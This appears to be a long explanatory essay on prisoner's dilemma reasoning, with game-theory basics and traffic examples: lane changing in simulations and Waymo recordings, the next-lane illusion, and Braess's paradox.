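# Why prisoner's dilemma reasoning matters for AI development: lessons from lane changes and traffic jams

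## What makes a situation a prisoner's dilemma?

A driver in a traffic jam sees a gap in the next lane, which seems to be moving faster than hers. If she takes it, she may gain a few car lengths, but the driver behind the gap has to brake. If everyone who sees a gap does the same, the braking may spread until all of them, including her, get home later than if nobody had changed lanes.

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its standard model for problems like traffic jams is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by taking a private gain, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had held back. People also apply this model to companies racing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Whether it fits either case depends on who gains what, and several other games are superficially similar.

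According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, an American military research body. In early 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker then explained the game to psychologists with a story about two prisoners, in which a prosecutor tempts each to confess against the other.

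### The game and its logic

Ann and Ben each make one choice at the same time, and neither can hold the other to a promise. Each can cooperate, which means holding back for their shared benefit, or defect, which means taking a private gain that leaves the other worse off. These labels don't imply that a move is morally good or bad. Two firms that keep their prices high together are cooperating in this sense, even though their customers pay more.

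Four payoffs describe the game. A player who defects alone gets the temptation payoff, T = 5. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R = 3. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P = 1. A player who cooperates alone gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. In the table, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

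If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives her more in both cases, which makes it her dominant move. She can work this out from her own payoffs, without knowing anything about Ben's character. Ben faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

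Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both players are cooperating, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one is cooperating, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both are defecting, a player who switches falls from 1 to 0. Ann and Ben both know they would get 3 each if they both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone.

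A situation is a prisoner's dilemma when its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, whatever the particular numbers. T > R makes defection the better choice against a cooperator, and P > S makes it the better choice against a defector. R > P means that both players do worse when they both defect than when they both cooperate. If any of these inequalities is reversed, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

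### Three games that look similar

The table below arranges the same four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, in different orders. Many more orders are possible, and *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* mentions a "periodic table" of such two-player games. The table here shows the ones people most easily confuse with the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | Ordering | T | R | P | S | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
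| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | both defect |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and either can desert to catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, so they need assurance about each other. How much they need depends on the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, Ann should cooperate if she thinks the chance that Ben will do so is better than one in three. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's harsher example, a share in the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a deserted stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter then needs to be more than 75%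 sure of her partner, so two well-meaning people could easily both end up hunting hares.

Assuring each player that the other will cooperate doesn't resolve a prisoner's dilemma. Even if Ann knows that Ben will cooperate, she gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. The same is true when the players move in turn. If the first player cooperates, the second still gains by defecting, whereas in a stag hunt, a second player who sees the first go after the stag has every reason to follow. David Hume described this kind of dilemma in the eighteenth century, using two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because neither expects anything in return once the help has been given, and both lose their harvests.

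In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants the other to yield, but a crash is the worst result for both. The drivers need a way to settle who yields, such as a right-of-way rule. Without one, each has a reason to act as if they would never yield.

In deadlock, both players defect and both prefer that to mutual cooperation, so neither needs a remedy. Bystanders may still suffer, but that conflict is between them and the players, and helping the players trust each other would not resolve it.

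Getting out of a true prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, repeating the game, or somehow linking the two choices, as they may be linked between agents that reason alike. A fine of more than 2 on every defection changes the payoffs enough to make cooperating the dominant move for Ann and Ben. A fine of 1.5 instead turns the game into chicken, because it lowers T to 3.5, which still beats R, and lowers P to −0.5, which is now worse than S. Enforcing fines also takes resources. In *Social Dilemmas*, Robyn Dawes (1980) gave the example of a collective farm that spends part of a worker's output on a policeman to stop him selling produce privately, when the policeman could have been farming. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 more to each player than mutual defection, so if policing reduces each player's payoff by more than 2, they would be better off leaving the dilemma in place.

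### Greed and fear

Researchers divide the incentive to defect into two parts, greed and fear. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines greed as T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear as P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. In Ann and Ben's game, greed is 2 and fear is 1. Both terms refer to differences in payoff, so they apply even to a player who feels neither emotion.

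*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses the distinction between greed and fear to sort the games. Chicken has greed without fear, the stag hunt has fear without greed, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. Deadlock also has both but lacks R > P, so showing that everyone is tempted to defect isn't enough to establish a dilemma. One also has to show that the players would prefer everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.

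Fear and greed need different remedies, and removing only one leaves a different problem. If somebody compensates lone cooperators, raising S from 0 to 2, fear is gone but greed remains, and Ann and Ben are playing chicken. If somebody instead caps the lone defector's winnings, lowering T from 5 to 2, greed is gone but fear remains. The game is then a stag hunt, in which a credible assurance can be enough to secure cooperation. The cap may be less promising in practice than it looks to me, since whoever imposes it needs power over the winner. Experiments have not settled which motive does more damage. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) reviews several studies in which more greed reduced cooperation while more fear had weaker or inconsistent effects, and several others in which either could undermine it.

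The players need not be equals, either. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions for each player separately, and one greedy player can be enough to produce a bad outcome for both. Suppose Ben's payoffs stay the same but Ann's T is 2, so she would rather cooperate if Ben does. Ben still defects whatever she does. If Ann knows his payoffs, she can predict this and will defect too, because she then gets 1 instead of 0. They end up with the same bad outcome as before, even though Ann never wanted to exploit Ben.

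### More than two players

Traffic involves more than two drivers, and for larger groups Dawes kept two conditions: each person gets more by defecting than by cooperating, no matter what the others do, and everyone gets more if all cooperate than if all defect. He called every such case a social dilemma, a term that now usually covers stag hunts and chicken as well. His example comes from Eugene, Oregon, where the authorities asked residents to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, and a resident who cycles still breathes the other drivers' exhaust. Each resident is therefore better off driving, even though all of them would be better off if everyone left their cars at home.

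Economists study the same structure with the public goods game. In one version, ten people have $10 each and can pay it into a common pot, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among all ten. Each $10 contribution becomes $30, but the contributor gets only $3 of that back and so loses $7. Everyone ends with $10 if nobody pays in, and with $30 if everybody does. But if nine people pay in and one holds out, the nine end with $27 each and the holdout with $37. With a hundred players and the same tripling, a contributor would get back only 30 cents of each $10, so the incentive to hold out grows with the size of the group.

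The holdout gains $7 and costs the other nine $27 in total, or $3 each. Typically, one person collects the gain, and the harm is spread so thinly that no single victim has much cause to complain. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) includes in its definition the requirement that the total harm to others exceed the defector's gain. Dawes preferred to avoid this test because it requires weighing one person's convenience against damage to another's lungs, whereas his two conditions only compare different payoffs to the same person. The test is easy to apply to dollars or minutes, and it shows whether a given defection leaves the group as a whole worse off, which his conditions do not.

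Some defectors do more harm than free riders. In the public goods example, the nine contributors still have $27 each, far more than the $10 they would have had if nobody had paid in. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, drew attention to cases where a lone defector leaves the cooperators worse off than if everyone had defected. In his example, everyone disarms except one party. The rest are then at that party's mercy, and would have been safer if everyone had kept their weapons.

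Large groups can also play chicken or a stag hunt. In many-player chicken, each person does better by cooperating when few others do, and by defecting when most others cooperate. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice only once most others cooperate, as with a lake that a single polluter would spoil. So whether a situation looks like a prisoner's dilemma may depend on how many people are already cooperating. More cooperation is also not always better. If all the herdsmen keep their cattle off a shared pasture, the grass goes to waste.

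Payoffs also depend on what people care about. Dawes pointed out that most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it. A table that counts only money or minutes may show a prisoner's dilemma when the people involved don't face one, because they also care about fairness or about one another.

### When the game repeats

Ann may behave differently if she expects to meet Ben again. Let δ be the weight she puts on the next round compared with this one, which can stand for her patience or for the chance that there is a next round. Suppose Ben follows the strategy that game theorists call Grim: he cooperates until Ann defects once, and then defects for ever. If she always cooperates, she gets

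3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). When δ is 0.5, both plans are worth 6. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14.

Above the threshold, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but permanent mutual defection remains one too. Repetition has made the game something like a stag hunt, so trust matters again. The threshold formula leaves out S, Ann's payoff when she cooperates and Ben defects. If she thinks he is equally likely to follow Grim or always defect, she needs a δ of at least 0.6 for cooperation to be worthwhile.

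Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory data from 2,415 people to test how far this holds. In the first round of the seventh repeated game, 14% of people cooperated when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49% when it could. When δ also passed the stricter test, which allows for doubt about the partner, 56% cooperated. Meeting the threshold clearly makes cooperation more likely, but many people still defect above it.

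The argument for cooperating is undermined if both players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both should defect. Their choices in the round before then can't affect the final one, so they should defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. Real players rarely reason this strictly, and often cooperate until close to the end.

Large numbers and anonymity do more damage to cooperation. Grim works because Ben knows who defected and will meet her again. Among thousands of strangers, a player is unlikely to meet the same person twice and even less likely to recognise them, so the effective δ falls towards zero and each encounter is close to a single game. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions this as an explanation for why people are more courteous in a village than in a large city. Punishment also becomes hard to target. In the public goods game,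 a player who stops contributing in order to punish one holdout costs each contributor $3, and the contributors may mistake this for another defection. Still, *The stability of conditional cooperation* describes a large body of experiments in which cooperation declines over anonymous rounds but rarely disappears.

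## Is changing lanes in a jam a prisoner's dilemma?

Drivers in heavy traffic are mostly strangers, so if changing lanes is a prisoner's dilemma, they can't rely on repeated encounters to encourage cooperation. But it is a prisoner's dilemma only if a driver saves time by moving over and, when everybody does it, the delays add up to more than each driver saves. In traffic simulations, both conditions hold at some densities, mostly when traffic is heavy but still moving. The evidence from real roads is weaker, and some of it suggests that drivers often change lanes to save time but don't save any.

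### An invented example with 100 drivers

Suppose 100 drivers are in the same slow traffic on the way home, and each can stay in her lane or weave between lanes. Weaving gets a driver home g = 60 seconds sooner. It also makes other people brake, which delays each of the other 99 drivers by c = 1 second. These numbers are illustrative.

Let k be the number of other drivers who weave. A driver who stays in her lane gets home k seconds late. A driver who weaves loses the same k seconds but gains 60. Weaving is therefore her dominant move, because it leaves her 60 seconds better off whether k is 0 or 99. If everyone reasons this way and weaves, k is 99 for each driver, and each gets home 99 − 60 = 39 seconds later than if they had all stayed in lane.

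The four payoffs can be read off by supposing that the other 99 drivers all do the same thing. In seconds, T = 60, R = 0, P = −39 and S = −99, which is the order for a prisoner's dilemma. For any number of drivers N, weaving is dominant when g > 0, and universal weaving leaves everyone worse off when (N − 1)c > g. The example is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(N − 1)c > g > 0.

When (N − 1)c > g, each weaver also delays the others by more in total than she saves. The first weaver saves 60 seconds and delays the others by 99 seconds in total. The weavers may not notice a problem, because as long as no more than 60 drivers weave, each weaver still gets home sooner than if nobody weaved, and only the drivers who stay in lane are worse off. If more than 61 drivers weave, the weavers are worse off too. A toll worth more than 60 seconds would remove the temptation, and so would having a single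 owner for all 100 cars, because she would count the 99 lost seconds as her own.

The condition fails in both free-flowing and standstill traffic. In free flow, the cars are so far apart that a driver can change lanes without making anyone brake, so c is close to zero. If c is 0.1 seconds, the others lose only 9.9 seconds in total, and if everyone weaves, each driver saves about 50 seconds overall. Weaving may be bad for safety, but it creates no dilemma in travel time. In a standstill, g is close to zero because there is no gap to move into or the next lane is just as stuck, so drivers have no reason to weave. Any dilemma should therefore lie somewhere between these extremes.

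The example leaves out at least two important things. It treats g as fixed, but the gaps that the first weaver uses may be gone once 50 others are looking for them. If weaving stopped saving time once most other drivers did it, the drivers would be playing a many-player game of chicken, with some weaving and others staying in their lanes. The example also spreads the harm evenly, whereas a car that brakes delays only the traffic behind it. A driver with 30 cars in front of her could lose at most 30 seconds to their weaving, so she would rather have everyone weave than nobody. She therefore doesn't face a prisoner's dilemma, though drivers at the back of the same jam may face a bad one.

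### What happens in simulated traffic

In a simulation, g and c follow from the rules for how the cars speed up and brake, so researchers don't have to guess them. They usually put two kinds of driver on the same road, vary the share of each kind, and compare their average speeds. If the pushier drivers are always faster, but everyone's speed falls as the share of pushier drivers rises, the drivers face a social dilemma.

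*Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues, 2014) builds on simulations from 2009 of a road that narrows from two lanes to one. In those simulations, cooperators kept to the lane that continued. Defectors took whichever lane was emptier, and those in the closing lane pushed in just before it ended. In dense traffic, their late merging made the jam worse for everybody, which created a many-player prisoner's dilemma. There was no dilemma when traffic flowed freely or had jammed completely.

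A lane closure creates conflict by forcing drivers to compete for space. The 2014 simulations tested whether lane changing alone is enough to create conflict. The simulated road was a two-lane loop with no exits or narrow points. Cooperators stayed in their starting lane, and defectors changed lanes to get ahead. The results varied with density, where 1 is a completely full road.

| Density | What the simulation produced |
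|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lane changing makes almost no difference |
| 0.141 | Everyone is best off if all drivers change lanes freely |
| 0.155 | Weak prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.179 | Everyone is best off if all drivers change lanes freely |
| 0.194 | Near-dilemma: traffic flows best when more than half of drivers, but not all, stay in lane |
| 0.211 | Prisoner's dilemma, more severe than at 0.155 |
| 0.244 | Near-dilemma: traffic flows best when fewer than half of drivers stay in lane |
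| 0.6 | Everyone is best off if all drivers change lanes freely |

So the dilemma comes and goes at middle densities, between 0.155 and 0.244, and Tanimoto and colleagues describe the benefit of cooperating at 0.155 as subtle. In the full jam at 0.6, a driver who moves into a small space between two stationary cars helps the traffic as a whole as well as herself. If "jam" means traffic that has nearly stopped, this model doesn't support the idea that changing lanes is a prisoner's dilemma.

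The middle is different because fast, dense traffic is fragile. When all the simulated drivers stayed in lane, traffic could keep moving quickly at densities where a small disturbance would have caused a jam, a state physicists call metastable. This state never appeared when all the drivers changed lanes. At these densities a driver is surrounded by other cars, so she has a strong incentive to look for a faster lane, and her lane change is the kind of disturbance that makes the flow collapse. Tanimoto, Fujiki and colleagues (2014) found much the same in *Dangerous drivers foster social dilemma structures hidden behind a traffic flow*, where the defectors were drivers who ignored the rules on lane changing and speed.

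### How one overtaking car can slow a whole road

In *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers*, Simão and Wardil (2020) studied overtaking on a single lane using the Nagel–Schreckenberg model, a standard tool in traffic research that is simple enough to follow a jam car by car. The road is a loop of cells, each of which holds one car or none. At every step, a car speeds up by one cell per step, to a maximum of five, and then slows down if it would otherwise hit the car in front. With probability p, it also slows by one for no reason, as real drivers do, before it moves.

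Simão and Wardil added drivers who overtake whenever they are going fast enough to land in front of the car ahead. They assumed the oncoming lane was empty, so oncoming traffic never blocked overtaking. The cooperators in this model are the drivers who never overtake.

With no random braking (p = 0), the traffic flow can be worked out by hand. Let J be the number of cars that pass a given point per step, and let d be the density in cars per cell. If nobody overtakes, J = 5d up to a density of 1/6, and J = 1 − d above that. If everybody overtakes, J is about 0.504d + 0.499 for densities between 1/9 and 1/3. Outside that range, J is the same as if nobody overtakes. Average speed is J/d. At a density of 1/6, drivers who never overtake have exactly five empty cells in front of them and travel at 5 cells a step. If they all overtake, J is about 0.583, and the average speed falls to 0.583 ÷ (1/6),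 or about 3.5. The same formulas give the other speeds in this table.

| Density (cars per cell) | Average speed if nobody overtakes | Average speed if everybody overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The loss occurs just after a car overtakes. When a stopped car starts to pull away, the car behind overtakes it and lands in the cell directly ahead, so the first car has to stop again. By then another car has come up behind it. The stopped car moves one cell, the new car overtakes it, and it has to stop once more. Its driver wants to overtake too but never has room. She moves forward one cell every two steps, and a queue builds up behind her in which each car moves 2 cells a step.

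One car leaves the front of this queue every two steps and speeds away, so the cars that have left are nine cells apart. If the density on the road is below 1/9, cars leave the queue faster than new ones reach it, and it shrinks. Above 1/9, the queue grows until cars arrive as fast as they leave. At a density of 1/6, the queue takes up a quarter of the road and contains half of the cars. Half of the drivers travel at speed 5 and half at speed 2, which gives the average of 3.5. At a density of 1/3, the queue fills the whole loop. Above that density, nobody has space to overtake, so whether drivers want to makes no difference.

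Without random braking, this isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma. If even one driver refuses to overtake, the pattern eventually breaks for good. At a density of 1/6, everyone then returns to a speed of 5. So a driver among 99 overtakers would go faster by not overtaking, at 5 instead of 3.5. Overtaking therefore isn't a dominant strategy, and mutual defection isn't an equilibrium. Simão and Wardil call this case a weaker version of the dilemma.

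A little random braking makes the dilemma more robust. Simão and Wardil ran simulations with random braking (p = 0.05) at a density of 0.18. Overtakers were faster than non-overtakers whatever the mix of drivers, but the average speed of all drivers fell as the share of overtakers rose. The differences in average speed were small because cars rarely had the chance to overtake, though the drivers who succeeded gained noticeably. Across their simulations, at most 2.6% of cars overtook in a given step, even when everyone was trying.

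When Simão and Wardil raised p to 0.2, the dilemma disappeared. Overtakers were still faster, but the average speed rose with their share, so everyone did best if everyone overtook. The researchers traced the difference to how far the braking spreads. At low p, the speeds of cars in a line of overtakers were closely correlated and one abrupt stop held up many cars behind it, whereas at high p the disturbance died out after a few cars. In the 100-driver example, frequent random braking shrinks (N − 1)c because fewer of the other drivers are affected. If random braking stands for drivers' reactions to a poor road surface, drivers do better overall by being patient on good roads and overtaking on bad ones. I wouldn't read too much into that, since p may stand for many other things.

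Real drivers also look ahead and see brake lights, so they seldom stop as abruptly as the cars in this model. Simão and Wardil tested overtaking in a more realistic model with both features. A dilemma appeared only when they made cars regain speed more slowly than they lost it. The harm from overtaking seems to depend on this difference. A driver who leaves the car behind enough room to keep its speed does little damage, however often she overtakes.

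### Courtesy can also slow traffic down

Cortés-Berrueco, Gershenson and Stephens (2016) found in *Traffic Games* that it can be wrong to equate polite driving with cooperation and pushy driving with defection. They simulated a two-lane motorway. Polite drivers used their indicators, slowed down to let others in, and changed lanes only if the car behind could keep its speed. Pushy drivers changed lanes whenever they could do so without a crash. Each driver chose between the two styles at random, but over time became more likely to choose whichever had worked for her.

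The researchers compared several rules for how drivers might count their gains and losses. Traffic moved best when drivers simply responded to their own changes in speed. The rule that made drivers most polite, by rewarding a good reputation, produced the worst mobility and jammed both lanes at 50 vehicles per kilometre. But lane changes caused fewer emergency stops under this rule, which probably means fewer accidents.

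Universal politeness in this model didn't leave the drivers better off in travel time, so by that measure it wasn't mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma sense. It may have been if the payoff is safety.

In *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, Ji and Levinson model a lane change as a game between two drivers. A sedan travelling at 20 metres per second comes up behind a slower SUV in the next lane. The sedan's driver can change lanes or stay, and the SUV's driver can give way or not. Each driver's cost is the value of lost time, at $25 an hour, plus the expected cost of a crash. Ji and Levinson compare the choices two selfish drivers would make with the choices that would minimise the pair's total cost.

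When the cars started between about 19 and 23 metres apart, the drivers' selfish choices cost the pair more than the cheapest joint outcome. The largest difference was $0.0031, or about half a second of time valued at $25 an hour. At longer distances there was no difference, because the sedan could pull across while the SUV carried on, which was also the cheapest outcome for the pair. Below 19 metres, neither driver had a clear best move, and costs were much higher because both drivers sometimes chose badly at once.

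Ji and Levinson call the middle range a social dilemma, but it isn't obviously a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The sedan's driver had no reason to, because in that range she was worse off under the choices that were best for the pair. Her situation with the SUV's driver was closer to an ordinary conflict of interest.

Ji and Levinson's model also overstated how selfish drivers are. They compared it with 744 lane changes recorded in 2005 on US-101, a highway in California. The model predicted that drivers in the target lane would almost never yield, but about 12% did. It also predicted that merging drivers would nearly always accelerate into the gap, but real drivers did so less often.

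### What Waymo's recordings show about real lane changes

Researchers choose the payoffs for simulated drivers, but in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) tried to work out the payoffs from how people drive. They used 20-second recordings from several American cities, made by Waymo's automated vehicles, which record the movements of the traffic around them ten times a second. They extracted 7,636 lane changes in which they could follow both the car that changed lanes and the car behind it in its new lane. Humans drove both cars in 5,397 of these, and one of the two was a Waymo vehicle in the other 2,239.

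Chung and colleagues first had to decide who was cooperating. They used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts cases into groups with similar measurements. It split the lane changers into two groups using ten measurements, such as how long the move took and how sharply the car crossed the line. One group took 3.6 seconds on average and ended up 1.4 metres per second faster than before. The other took 4.6 seconds and ended up slightly slower. The researchers labelled the quick group defectors and the gentle group cooperators. They sorted the cars behind in the same way, using four measurements. Among these cars, the cooperators slowed by 5 metres per second on average, while the defectors sped up by 1.5.

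By these labels, 69% of the Waymo vehicles that changed lanes cooperated, compared with 58% of human drivers. Among the cars behind, the figures were 33% and 26%.

Nobody can observe a driver's payoffs directly, so Chung and colleagues inferred them from behaviour. They assumed that each driver observes the situation just before the lane change, which they described with 11 variables for the speeds, gaps and accelerations of the nearby cars. They modelled the payoff from each outcome as a weighted sum of those variables, fixed the payoff from mutual defection at zero, and searched for the weights that made the observed behaviour most likely. They also assumed that each driver responds to what the other is likely to do and chooses the better option more often, but not every time. Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium.

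They used the weights to calculate T, R, P and S for each driver in each lane change, then checked which game the payoffs matched. These are their counts, added up over all 7,636 cases.

| Game | For the lane changer | For the car behind |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85 (1.1%) | 381 (5.0%) |
| Stag hunt | 180 (2.4%) | 413 (5.4%) |
| Chicken | 4 (0.1%) | 54 (0.7%) |
| No social dilemma | 7,367 (96.5%) | 6,788 (88.9%) |

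About 4% of lane changes looked like a social dilemma to the driver changing lanes, and about 11% did to the driver behind, but the same lane change rarely looked like one to both. Both drivers faced a prisoner's dilemma in only 1 of the 5,397 lane changes between human drivers, and in none of those that involved a Waymo vehicle. In 86% of all cases, neither driver faced any kind of social dilemma.

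This suggests that a lane change is almost never a prisoner's dilemma between the two drivers involved, but there are several reasons not to take it at face value.

One weakness is that the labels count a driver as cooperating when she brakes hard because someone has cut in front of her, although she may have had no choice. This also affects the payoffs inferred from her behaviour. Chung and colleagues print the payoffs for one lane change between two human drivers. The driver behind gets her highest payoff, 2.08, when the other driver cuts in and she gives way, but gets −1.96 if both cooperate. Few drivers would say they want this. She probably braked to avoid a collision, and the method counted it as a preference. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the terms "cooperative" and "defective" are open to interpretation.

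A deeper problem is that a driver's choices reveal only some of her preferences among the payoffs. She controls only her own move, so her behaviour can show whether she prefers T to R when the other driver cooperates, or P to S when the other driver defects. It can't show whether she prefers R to P, because she never gets to choose between both cooperating and both defecting. The equations have the same gap, since adding the same amount to a lane changer's R and T would not change any predicted choice. The ranking of R and P must therefore come from the fitting procedure, which includes a penalty on large weights, and not from the driving data. Since R > P is what distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock, the counts in the table are best treated as rough.

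The data also include no encounters between two automated vehicles. They cover only completed lane changes, so they leave out every case in which the driver behind closed the gap and the other driver gave up, and those cases may be the most contested. Chung and colleagues say they aimed to develop a method, not to draw conclusions from this data set, which has known inaccuracies.

Even perfect data on pairs of cars would miss most of the harm in a traffic jam, because it falls on drivers further back. In the 100-driver example, a weaver gains 60 seconds and delays the driver directly behind her by 1 second. Counting only those two drivers, N is 2 and (N − 1)c is 1, far less than 60. A researcher who studied that jam one pair at a time would find no prisoner's dilemma, although all 100 drivers are in one. The Waymo results therefore don't contradict the simulations, because they cover only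 the conflict between neighbours, while the simulations cover the whole road.

Chung and colleagues also simulated where the inferred payoffs would lead. They placed 400 vehicles on a grid, where each played lane-changing games with its neighbours and tended to copy neighbours of its own type that were doing better. Cooperation became more common overall in every scenario they tried, whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the vehicles were automated. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the same uncertain payoffs. It also assumes that drivers can tell how well other drivers are doing and learn from them, which is hard on a road full of strangers. The researchers had to assume that automated vehicles would behave towards each other as they do towards humans.

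### Is the next lane really faster?

This assumes that a driver who changes lanes has judged the gain correctly. In *Are Those Other Drivers Really Going Faster?*, Redelmeier and Tibshirani argue that drivers tend to overestimate it, a finding they first published in *Nature* in 1999. Even if both lanes have the same average speed, drivers in stop-and-go traffic don't spend as much time passing other cars as being passed, though they may expect to.

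Redelmeier explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Lane-Hoppers Alert* that this happens because cars spread out when they go fast and bunch up when they slow down. Suppose your lane starts moving and you pass 20 bunched-up cars in 20 seconds. Then your lane stops, and the same 20 cars pass you, now spread out, one every three seconds. After 80 seconds you are level with them again, so neither lane was faster, but you spent 20 seconds overtaking and 60 seconds being overtaken. Stanford Magazine's *a case of lane envy* points out that you also look forwards when you drive, so the cars you have passed disappear from view while those that have passed you stay in sight.

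Redelmeier and Tibshirani tested the illusion with a video filmed from a car in congested traffic. According to Discover's *the physics of changing lanes*, they showed driving students a four-minute clip in which the car was moving slightly faster than the next lane. Seventy percent thought the next lane was faster, and 65% said they would try to switch into it. Watching a video isn't the same as driving, and students may judge speeds worse than experienced drivers do.

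The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected, in *Why cars in the next lane do go faster*, that drivers who think the next lane is faster are often right. A slow lane is usually more crowded than a fast one, so at any moment more drivers are in slow lanes. Suppose one lane has 60 cars per kilometre and moves at 20 km/h, while the next has 30 cars per kilometre and moves at 40 km/h. Two-thirds of the drivers are in the slow lane, and they are right to think the other lane is faster.

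This objection doesn't explain why the students misjudged the lanes they saw in the video. Bostrom's argument is also about which lane is faster when a driver looks, but whether she should move depends on which lane will be faster over the next few minutes. If the lanes take turns being faster, as they often do in stop-and-go traffic, she may arrive in the faster lane just as it slows down.

If changing lanes doesn't really save a driver time, the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the 100 drivers in the invented example each believe weaving saves them 60 seconds, when it saves nothing. They all weave, and each gets home 99 seconds late, instead of the 39 seconds if the saving were real. This result is worse than in the dilemma, but it is easier to fix because no driver has to give anything up. Redelmeier's advice to "resist small temptations to change lanes" would then be good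 advice for each driver even if nobody else followed it, whereas a driver who really would save 60 seconds has no selfish reason to follow it.

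## What happens when every car picks its own fastest route?

Choosing the fastest road, like changing lanes, can slow other drivers down. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can lengthen everyone's journey, even if it attracts no extra traffic. This effect, known as Braess's paradox, can be a prisoner's dilemma with thousands of players.

### A shortcut that makes everyone late

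Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either A or B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B. The drivers split evenly, because if one route had more cars, it would be slower and some of its drivers would switch. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so everyone gets to End in 65 minutes.

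Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. A driver can take the narrow road to A, cross to B, and take the other narrow road to End. The first driver to try this needs only about 40 minutes. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still less than the 45 minutes on a wide road, so taking the shortcut is every driver's dominant move. But when they all take it, the journey takes 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before the shortcut opened. Nobody gains by going back to her old route, which would now take 85 minutes.

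The city could solve this by closing the shortcut, and real closures have sometimes sped up traffic. Traffic moved faster around Seoul after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, and congestion eased around 42nd Street in Manhattan when New York closed the street for Earth Day in 1990. Neither case proves that Braess's paradox was the cause, though, because Braess assumed a fixed number of drivers, and some people stop driving when a road closes. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges got busier, but fewer cars crossed the river in total.

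### What if only some drivers cooperate?

Suppose the shortcut stays open, but m drivers agree to avoid it and split evenly between the two old routes. Each narrow road then carries everyone except the m/2 members who are using the other route. That is 4,000 − m/2 cars, so the road takes 40 − m/200 minutes. A member uses one narrow road and one wide road, and needs

85 − m/200 minutes.

Everyone else uses both narrow roads, and needs

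80 − m/100 minutes.

| Drivers who avoid the shortcut (m) | Their journey | Journey by the shortcut | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.5 min | 75 min | 75.9 min |
| 1,000 | 80 min | 70 min | 72.5 min |
| 2,000 | 75 min | 60 min | 67.5 min |
| 3,000 | 70 min | 50 min | 65 min |
| 4,000 | 65 min | (nobody takes it) | 65 min |

Members of the agreement beat the original 80 minutes only if there are more than 1,000 of them. A smaller group lengthens its own members' trips while shortening everyone else's. Whatever the group's size, free riders always benefit more than members. For every 200 drivers who join, members save another minute and free riders save two.

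This makes the group hard to hold together. A member who goes back to the shortcut saves about 5 + m/200 minutes, so the temptation to quit grows with the group, from 10 minutes saved when there are 1,000 members to 25 when everyone has joined. As in any prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, and the members need something that commits them to staying off the shortcut, such as a toll on it. A commenter on *Superrationality and network flow control*, a forum post about internet traffic, worked out the same threshold of 1,000 and suggested that software agents might cross it if each could prove to the others which route it would take.

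### The price of anarchy

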